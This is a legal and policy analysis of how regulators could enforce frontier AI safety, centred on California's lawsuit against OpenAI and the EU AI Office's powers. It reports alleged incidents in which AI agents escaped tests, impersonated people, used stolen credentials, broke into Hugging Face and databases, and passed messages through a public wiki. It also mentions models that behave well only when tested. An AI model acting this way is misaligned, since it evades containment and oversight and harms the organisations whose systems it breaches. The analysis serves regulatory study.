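Another weakness, seen in opioid litigation, is that courts disagree about what old laws cover. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million for creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the whole community shares. The state's supreme court reversed the decision in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not apply to making and selling a lawful product. By then drug companies and distributors were agreeing to settlements that eventually exceeded $50 billion, but OxyContin, the best-known of the drugs, had been on sale since 1996.

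California's courts have been more receptive. Local governments there sued makers of lead paint in 2000. In 2017 an appeals court upheld most of a nuisance judgment against the companies because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

| | Inspectorate | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Engineers and scientists on the staff | Lawyers, who hire experts for each case |
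| Access before an incident | Can visit and demand records without suspecting a breach | Can issue subpoenas, but seldom has a reason to before something goes wrong |
| Speed | Can stop an activity the same day | Months to file a case, often years to finish it |
| Remedies | Notices, conditions on permission to operate, and in Britain prosecution | Court orders, penalties, repayment and negotiated settlements |
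| Independence | Relies on the industry for information and often for fees | Usually elected, so sensitive to voters, donors and headlines |
| Cost | A permanent staff | Little between cases, a lot during them |
| Consistency | Can apply one approach to every firm | Depends on whom the state sues and which judge hears the case |

### People v. OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company, and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit follows the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The claims below are Bonta's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

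In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and destructive, yet deliberately removed safeguards when testing them and ran the tests in a flawed environment without proper oversight, all while assuring the public that the tests were strictly controlled. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He notes that, by its own account, OpenAI did not learn of the loss of control until days after the attack, when Hugging Face told the company about it.

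Bonta also says that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents "over 80 times during testing". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The complaint mentions unauthorised access to code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. The total is hard to judge without knowing how serious each incident was or how many tests OpenAI ran. But if OpenAI told the public about only a third of the incidents, that matters to the deception claim even if most were minor.

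The legal claims rest on two older laws. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Vinyas (2026), in *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, breaks down how Bonta uses each part of it:

- **Unlawful:** OpenAI created a public nuisance, which is itself against the law.
- **Unfair:** It developed highly capable models without safeguards that matched the risk.
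- **Fraudulent:** It made misleading statements about safety, and its agents used impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials to get into other people's systems.

The claim about the agents' own deception is the most unusual. In California, a business can commit a fraudulent practice without meaning to deceive anyone, so Bonta would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to impersonate people. However, the test is normally whether the practice was likely to deceive members of the public, and OpenAI could argue that a login system is not a member of the public. The claim about OpenAI's safety statements is more conventional and probably stronger, because a court can compare those statements with the company's records.

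The second law is the part of California's Civil Code on public nuisance. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company did not interfere with a right shared by a considerable number of people. Bonta answers that almost anything connected to the internet could be at risk next time. He has one advantage over the states that sued opioid makers. Those companies could say they lost control of their pills after selling them, but OpenAI was running the agents itself.

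### The dispute over subpoenas

California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI in September. His office served a subpoena on the company on 30 September, according to its press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued 47 days later, alleging that OpenAI had "thwarted" his investigation. He says the company sent a "smattering of publicly available information", blog posts that he calls self-serving, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), he alleges in the complaint that the company "failed to substantially comply".

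OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to. A company can have legitimate reasons to withhold documents, such as legal privilege or an overly broad request, and no court has yet decided whether OpenAI had such reasons. But if Bonta is right, the company gave more to the METR and Redwood researchers, whom it had invited, than to the state official who could penalise it. His lawsuit also lets him seek the documents through discovery.

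Bonta already had some influence over OpenAI's safety practices. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026, citing Politico). The Hugging Face attack happened despite the agreement, and an internal committee is no substitute for outsiders with a right to see the company's records.

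### Remedies and OpenAI's response

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. He also wants it to return money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations, and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant.

The penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Headwaters Wire says the agents took in the attack, they would owe $88 million. The total could be even higher if the court counted misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

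Even $88 million would matter less to OpenAI than a strict order about testing, but the order would need to be specific. LabMD escaped an order to maintain reasonable security because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not said what the company must do, and Bonta could face the same problem if he asks only for adequate safeguards. To avoid it, his lawyers will have to decide how a frontier developer should isolate its tests, which an inspectorate's engineers would be better able to do.

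OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards. These measures could persuade a judge that some of the orders are unnecessary, but they do not address the claim that OpenAI's earlier statements were misleading.

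The complaint about being singled out has some merit. Derek Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on written instructions to restrain them. A common practice can still be careless, as the court held in *The T. J. Hooper*. Bonta was also investigating more widely, and Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that he was "looking very closely" at Anthropic. But a judgment against OpenAI would not bind its rivals, whereas an inspectorate could require every developer to fix the same weakness at once.

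### Why does the lawsuit not use SB 53?

SB 53 was in force throughout the incident, and only Bonta's office can enforce it. But the complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, and Vinyas's breakdown of the claims does not include SB 53.

Headwaters Wire reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring that its own Preparedness Framework called for. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its framework, by up to $1 million per violation. Surprisingly, Bonta instead uses the promises he says OpenAI broke to support a case about deception and unfairness, at $2,500 per violation.

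Bonta most likely relied on the Unfair Competition Law because SB 53 fits the facts badly. SB 53's frameworks concern catastrophic risk, so he would have had to connect the missing monitoring to a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, but the agents had mostly been trying to find out how a test was scored. Unclear wording in the framework could also have given OpenAI a defence. The Unfair Competition Law avoids both difficulties, and California judges have decades of experience with it.

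Another possibility is that Attorney General Bonta does not yet have the evidence. Under SB 53, according to the law firm O'Melveny, developers send their assessments of risk from internal use to the Office of Emergency Services, while the Attorney General seeks the penalties. If discovery produces proof that OpenAI broke its framework, Bonta could ask the court to let him add a claim.

The newer statute did not give Bonta an obvious case about the kind of failure legislators had worried about. The older law partly restores the general duty they left out, because asking whether OpenAI's safeguards matched the risk is very close to asking whether it took reasonable care. But the word "unfair" gives developers much less guidance than SB 1047 did. Opponents complained that the bill's duty was too vague, though it defined the harms it covered and listed factors for judging a developer's conduct.

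SB 53 may still help Bonta indirectly. When a developer must publish a safety framework, the state can compare its written promises with its conduct.

### The other enforcers

Fifteen other states have demanded answers from OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who speak up, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The coalition relies on various state and federal consumer protection and data privacy statutes rather than a single law. Alabama, a coalition member, announced its own subpoena in August in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Florida had sued OpenAI in June, before the attack.

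Pennsylvania's announcement also illustrates the problem of expertise. The state accused OpenAI of having "released" an experimental model. MyChesCo's *States Press OpenAI Over AI-Driven Security Breach* notes that, by OpenAI's account, the attack involved one of its other models and an internal prototype that the company never meant to release. The difference matters because a rule about releasing models would not have prevented an escape during a test.

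The FTC is also investigating. It confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Its authority is nationwide, but it would be using the same ban on unfair and deceptive practices that it used against Wyndham. OpenAI may therefore have to satisfy several enforcers with different demands, and none of them has the ONR's power to approve a test before it starts.

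The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services could grow into an inspectorate. It will receive developers' reports, write rules, and be able to share what it learns with the state's Attorney General. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report based on anonymised incident data. The department already examines banks and insurers, so it has experience supervising reluctant firms.

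But the office cannot yet do most of what an inspectorate does. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office itself can fine a developer only $1,000 a day, and only for failing to file an ownership statement or correct false information in it. The Attorney General seeks the larger penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act does not expressly empower the office to enter a developer's premises or halt a dangerous test. The office must also wait for developers to report incidents, and they need not report a loss of control as such unless it causes death or injury, so the July incident would probably not have qualified.

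### Could federal law override the states?

Congress has not passed a law that overrides state AI statutes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In November a coalition of 36 attorneys general, including California's Rob Bonta, opposed a similar provision in a defence bill, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress left the provision out. President Trump then issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot cancel a state statute by itself, so SB 53 remains in force while the administration seeks a federal law.

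A federal law might override state AI statutes but leave older general laws in place. There is a precedent in nuclear power, where only the federal government may regulate the radiation safety of American plants. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court still allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law over a worker's contamination with plutonium. If Congress treated AI the same way, it could abolish New York's office but still allow suits like Bonta's. Unless Congress replaced the office with a federal inspectorate, enforcement would be left to attorneys general, who are slower and less likely to prevent an accident.

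Courts could also strike down state laws on free speech grounds. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could undermine other disclosure laws as well. SB 53 is vulnerable to this argument because it relies heavily on publication. A law that had inspectors read documents in confidence would probably be safer, because developers would not have to tell the public anything.

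### Combining the two

The Volkswagen emissions case shows how inspectors and attorneys general can work together. In 2014 researchers in West Virginia found that some of the company's diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests. Engineers at the California Air Resources Board ran further tests and questioned the company. In 2015 the board and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the next year's models until Volkswagen explained the results, and the company admitted that its software recognised the tests and changed how the engine ran. Government lawyers then took over. California's Attorney General obtained $86 million in penalties, and a federal settlement provided up to $14.7 billion, mostly to compensate owners and repair environmental damage.

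Lawyers alone would have struggled to find the software, and the engineers could not have won car owners that much money. AI regulators would need the same mix of skills, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test poses a very similar problem.

For frontier AI, the inspectorate should have the right to see test records, visit without an invitation and stop a dangerous test while it investigates. Because there are so few developers, a few dozen specialists might be enough. The Attorney General should step in when a developer hides evidence, defies an order or misleads the public. The Attorney General should also keep an independent power to sue in case the inspectorate becomes too friendly with the industry, as the NRC did at Davis-Besse. California could build the inspectorate within the Office of Emergency Services, which already receives incident reports and would gain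 powers over computing under Senator Becker's bill.

The hardest part would be keeping developers candid. An engineer is less likely to admit a mistake to an inspector if the admission will be used in a lawsuit. British law partly deals with this. When an inspector compels someone to answer questions, prosecutors cannot use the answers against that person, though they can still use the firm's documents. An AI law could copy that rule and reduce penalties for developers that report a failure promptly. It should not protect a developer that keeps reporting the same failure without fixing it.

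## How is the EU AI Office supervising model providers?

The AI Office is the closest thing to an inspectorate for frontier AI. It can demand documents, test models and, as a last resort, take them off the EU market. By early December 2026, it had relied on talks with developers and written requests for information. Older safety regulators also start with talks, but these work only if firms believe that tougher measures will follow.

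### What the Office can do

The Office's mildest formal power is to request information. Article 91 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, lets the Commission request the documents providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. A request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. If a provider does not answer, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. The Commission can also fine a provider for a misleading or incomplete answer.

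If the answers are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators can ask for the model's weights, the computers that run it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. This is sensible because a developer that could watch the evaluation might train its next model to pass it.

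When choosing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts those experts had with a provider in the previous 12 months. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work with the developers, so the Commission may often have to choose between experienced experts and independent ones.

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request corrective measures, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. It can request steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the clause does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission can request mitigation only after it has evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. It can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without an evaluation, but a fine does not by itself mitigate the risk.

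The Commission can also restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before requesting any measure, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer remedies that the Commission can make binding.

Before fining a provider, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the provider its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. It has five years from the conduct to impose the fine. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

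In an emergency, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures before opening proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an initial look at the evidence must suggest a breach. This power is the Office's closest equivalent to a British prohibition notice. However, the regulation's stated legal basis is two clauses of the Act about the procedure for evaluations and fines, so a provider could argue that the Commission cannot create such a drastic power in a procedural regulation.

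### From talks to formal requests

The Office began "technical compliance dialogues" with providers in August 2025, a year before it could compel them to answer. The European Commission calls the dialogues the Office's "first tool of choice". It said they would continue after the Office gained formal powers, with those powers kept in reserve for when dialogue was not enough. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found supervision in this period "very cooperative". The dialogues are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much effect they had.

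On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the Office sent its first formal requests. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they would prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The Office also asked how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored models after release. It sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

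Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some providers received no request because the Office had already been in close dialogue with them. Companies therefore have a reasonable incentive to cooperate, since doing so can spare them a formal demand. But OpenAI and Anthropic were both talking to the Office, and agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems that summer. Either the dialogues had not covered how the companies contained their tests, or they had covered it and failed to prevent the escapes.

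The Commission became more forceful in September. On 7 September it confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board. Article 55 requires prompt reporting, but the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report had arrived. Four days later he told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, noted that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents, but thought one unlikely.

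In October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). On 9 October the Office's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, held a special meeting on loss of control.

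In November, the Commission asked more questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was "currently assessing the replies". That was still the position on 6 December, when Stanciuc (2026) summarised the report in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

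### What makes persuasion credible?

This sequence follows the enforcement pyramid that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). The regulator starts at the pyramid's wide base with persuasion, and most cases should end there. If a firm does not respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, then civil penalties, then prosecution, and finally suspension or revocation of the firm's licence.

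Ayres and Braithwaite argued that firms obey the law for mixed reasons, including profit, reputation and a wish to do the right thing. Punishing every firm at its first mistake wastes money and makes willing firms hostile, but firms that don't care will exploit a regulator that only persuades. A regulator that starts gently and escalates when a firm fails to respond can treat the two groups differently without knowing in advance which is which. The threat of severe sanctions also makes early talks more productive, but only if firms think the regulator would use them.

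HSE works in much the same way and publishes a policy explaining how it decides. Its inspectors can give advice, serve a notice or prosecute, and they don't have to start with advice if they find a serious danger. Under the policy, they should normally prosecute if, for example, a breach caused a death, a firm ignored a notice or someone deliberately deceived an inspector.

The table compares the Office's options with HSE's.

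| AI Office | Closest HSE equivalent | Used against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical compliance dialogue | Advice from an inspector | Yes |
| Request for information | Demand for documents | Yes |
| Model evaluation | Inspection | None announced |
| Binding commitments or mitigation measures | Improvement notice | None announced |
| Fine | Prosecution | No, but proceedings are reportedly in preparation |
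| Interim ban, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Prohibition notice | No, but a spokesperson mentioned recall in September |

The Office's main weakness is in the middle of the enforcement pyramid. An HSE inspector who thinks a firm is breaking the law can serve an improvement notice with a deadline. If a provider refused when the AI Office asked it to cut its test agents off from the internet, the Office would have to evaluate the model and find a serious systemic risk before it could request mitigation. It could instead seek a fine, which might take years, or have the model withdrawn, which would also harm every European business that had built a product on it. A provider might well expect none of this to happen soon.

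Binding commitments from providers partly fill the gap, because a provider may prefer to offer a remedy rather than wait for the Commission to choose one. The Office could also make escalation easier to predict. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines describe a collaborative, staged and proportionate approach, but unlike HSE's policy they do not list the circumstances in which the regulator would normally penalise a provider. If the Office committed in advance to a few specific responses, such as opening proceedings whenever a provider hides an incident, providers would take the next dialogue more seriously.

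The pyramid fits catastrophic risks less well than ordinary ones because it relies on repeated dealings, in which a firm that cheats this year faces a heavier penalty next year. If a firm's first serious failure could kill thousands of people, the regulator cannot wait for that failure to learn that persuasion was not working. Near misses such as the summer's escapes therefore deserve a stronger response than their damage alone would justify.

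### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

The Commission has done similar supervision under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The main duties began to apply in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X that December, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that the early cases still mattered, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw that the Commission would use its powers.

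The case against X shows how slow the Commission's enforcement can be. The Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening proceedings, and had still decided only part of the case. A frontier developer may release several generations of models in two years.

A better precedent for the AI Office is TikTok Lite, a version of the app that paid users in vouchers for watching videos. TikTok launched the reward scheme in France and Spain in April 2024 without first giving the Commission an assessment of its risks, such as addiction. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and said it intended to suspend the scheme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later, and in August the Commission accepted TikTok's binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

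The threat probably worked because it was specific, immediate and easy to carry out. TikTok lost only a new feature in two countries. An AI developer would fight much harder over its best model, and the Commission would be more reluctant to withdraw a model that thousands of companies depended on. The Office would do better to threaten a smaller restriction, such as limiting a single risky capability until outsiders had tested it.

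The DSA also showed that enforcement against American companies has political consequences. After the X fine, the US State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law, from entering the country. Most of the developers the AI Office supervises are also American, and they know the Commission has to weigh such consequences.

### Is the Office large enough?

The AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer Virkkunen gave before August 2026. The Office may have grown since. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

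Christoph considers the Office "significantly underresourced". He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended that it have at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its figure is not a neutral estimate. Christoph also notes that the Commission's Digital Services Act team was larger and could draw on years of experience in competition law.

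The forty people have to read risk assessments and incident reports as well as inspect a dozen or so frontier developers. They would seem enough for the inspections alone, but investigating a single incident can take as much work as the METR and Redwood inquiry into OpenAI. The Office could not investigate in that depth every loss of control that California's Attorney General alleges, let alone similar incidents at other companies.

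A 2026 amendment to the AI Act also added to the Office's workload by making it responsible for AI systems that run on their provider's own general-purpose model and for those built into very large platforms and search engines. The first group includes ChatGPT and its rivals, so staff who might have studied containment may instead have to check whether chatbots tell users they are talking to a machine.

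The Office has outside help. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, would advise it on testing, and that it had opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But most members of the Scientific Panel have other jobs, and ENISA depends on access the companies give voluntarily.

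In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain, two other groups and several researchers complained that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as reported evaluation results. This would be a better use of new staff than sending more requests, because a provider has little reason to fear giving a misleading answer if the Office cannot check it.

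### Do the duties reach a test?

The expected proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic face a legal obstacle because the summer's escapes happened during internal tests. Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model is placed on the market or put into service, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. For this reason, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the cases as a test of the rules.

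Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say an agent's escape means its provider has put it into service.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an unnamed Commission official told Euronews "we won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU.

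The comparison is a reason to regulate such tests, but it does not show that this Act already does. The exclusion ends when a provider supplies a model commercially, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was not a supply. Under EU competition law, the Commission can act against foreign conduct that has effects inside the EU, but that principle concerns a law's territorial reach and does not determine which activities the law covers.

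Two passages in the Act give the official's argument some support. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent that escapes onto the internet is acting in the real world. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data, and an escape does not fit that definition. Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, exempts a developer's purely internal use of its own model only if, among other things, the use does not affect the rights of people in the EU. An attack that exposed European users' data could fail that condition. But the recital concerns internal business processes, not tests, and cannot override an article.

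The Commission's other answer relies on risk assessment. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. In full, the argument would run as follows:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic already sell models with systemic risk in the EU, so Article 55 binds them.
2. Article 55 requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from the development of such models, as well as from their release or use.
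3. An agent that escapes from a test and attacks other organisations is a risk that stems from development.
4. A provider that runs such tests without properly assessing that risk therefore breaches Article 55, even if the Act does not regulate the test itself.

The argument is strongest if an escaped agent ran on a model already on sale in the EU, because the exclusion covers only work done before release. Euronews reported that the incidents happened before the models reached the EU market. If that is correct, the Commission would have to show that Article 55 also covers a provider's unreleased models.

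Other parts of the Act suggest that it might. Providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which can happen before release. Under Recital 115, they should report a serious incident caused by "the development or use" of a model. Article 92(7) (reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) allows the Office to ask about a model's internal testing and the provider's internal safeguards before requesting access to the model.

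The lawyers can read each of these passages more narrowly. A duty to notify the Commission about a model does not require the provider to contain it. The Office may need to know about internal tests only to judge whether the released model is safe. A risk can "stem from" development but cause harm only after release, for instance if careless training produces a model that later deceives its users. This reading still gives the word "development" a purpose and keeps the ordinary meaning of the exclusion.

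Scannell's reading is closer to the wording of the exclusion, but the Commission's better serves the purpose of Article 55. The Court of Justice usually interprets exceptions narrowly and gives weight to a law's purpose, so the Commission has a real chance of winning, but it would be unwise to rest a whole case on this point.

Timing is another difficulty, because the attack on Hugging Face happened in July and the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August. A provider could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights restricts retroactive penalties.

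The Commission would have a stronger case if it concentrated on what the companies did after 2 August. It could ask whether they reported incidents promptly, answered its requests fully and updated the risk assessments for the models they already sell. November's questions suggest that it may take this approach. If a provider learned in July that its agents could break out of a test and did not reconsider the risks of its released models, the Commission could pursue the provider without settling whether the Act covers tests.

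That approach would still leave a gap, because taking a model off the EU market does not stop its developer from testing it in California. If the lawyers are right about the exclusion, a developer that used its most capable model only for its own research would have almost no obligations to the AI Office for that model, however dangerous the research was.

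## What penalties would make developers comply?

Even when a law clearly covers a developer's conduct, breaking it may cost less than complying. California and New York cap their fines so low that the fines alone probably won't change a large developer's behavior. The EU's cap is high enough to matter, but only if the developer thinks the Commission is fairly likely to catch the violation and impose a fine near the maximum.

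### The maximum fines

| Law | First violation | Later violations | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model | 30% of that cost | The violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | Only large frontier developers pay |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | Only large frontier developers pay |
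| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Under the bill text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a court would have based the penalty on the market price of the computing power used to train the model, leaving out salaries and data. A developer whose model barely met the $100 million threshold would have owed at most about $10 million for a first violation. But the Attorney General could also have claimed damages, including punitive damages, so a developer that had caused serious harm might have paid far more.

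Under SB 53's penalty section (Counsel Stack, *California § 22757.15*, 2025), a smaller developer that hides a critical safety incident breaks the law but owes no penalty. California legislators had cut the penalty cap from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and New York made the same tenfold cut to both of its penalty figures. New York's RAISE Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but sets no penalty for them, and the law firm Davis Polk points out that the state cannot enforce that ban.

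Christoph says the EU has a lower ceiling on fines for providers that withhold information, at 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the text of the European Commission's *Article 101* contains no such figure. Its 3% ceiling covers breaching the Act, giving false or incomplete answers, refusing access to a model and ignoring a requested measure. The lower figure probably comes from Article 99, which applies it to firms that mislead national authorities or certification bodies, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*.

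If the maximum penalty for withholding evidence were lower than the maximum for the breach itself, developers would have a reason to withhold it. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could pay up to $600 million for a serious breach. If the penalty for withholding the evidence were at most $200 million, the developer might choose to withhold it.

### How large must a fine be?

A developer that cares only about money will comply if

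p × F > G

where p is the probability that it will have to pay a penalty, F is the size of the penalty and G is what it gains by breaking the law.

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue saves $50 million by skipping a precaution, and expects a 10% chance of being fined. The fine must be more than $500 million, or 2.5% of annual revenue, for the expected penalty to exceed the savings.

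SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.005% of this developer's revenue. The expected penalty is $100,000, and even if the developer were certain to pay the full $1 million, it would still gain $49 million. A court could count several violations, but it would have to find more than 500 to deter the developer. The earlier cap of $10 million would not have deterred it either. SB 1047 would have come closer. If the model had cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one.

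Only the EU's maximum is large enough to make the developer comply. Three per cent of $20 billion is $600 million, so at a 10% chance of a penalty, the expected penalty is $60 million. But if the developer puts that chance below about 8%, breaking the law becomes profitable again. Delay also weakens the deterrent. The Commission took two years to fine X, and if the developer's cost of capital is 10% a year, $600 million in two years is worth about $496 million today. The Commission would also have to impose nearly the full maximum, which it could justify only for a grave breach.

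The gain could easily exceed $50 million. If skipping a test lets a developer release a model a month before its rivals and earn an extra $500 million, the fine would have to exceed $5 billion, or a quarter of the developer's revenue, to deter the breach. None of these laws allows a fine that large for a single breach.

Raising the probability of a penalty is often more practical than raising the fine. If the chance of a penalty were 50%, a fine of just over $100 million would deter the developer in the original example. An inspectorate that checks every frontier developer each year could therefore rely on fines a court would accept as proportionate.

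The formula leaves out some reasons to comply. A developer that breaks the law may lose customers and staff, or have to compensate victims, and some companies obey the law because it is the law. The formula also treats the company as one person. Shareholders bear the fine, while the manager who skipped the precaution may already have collected a bonus. This is one argument for penalising executives personally.

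### When a developer cannot pay

Having to compensate victims gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm, but only up to the value of its assets, because it cannot pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that firms able to cause greater losses than they can pay for will therefore tend to take too little care.

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets, and its model has a 0.6% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. A safeguard costing $100 million a year would cut the chance to 0.5%, preventing an expected $1 billion of harm a year, ten times its cost. If the developer has to pay for any catastrophe, however careful it was, it can still lose only its $20 billion. The safeguard would therefore save it an expected $20 million a year, so it would do better financially to skip the safeguard.

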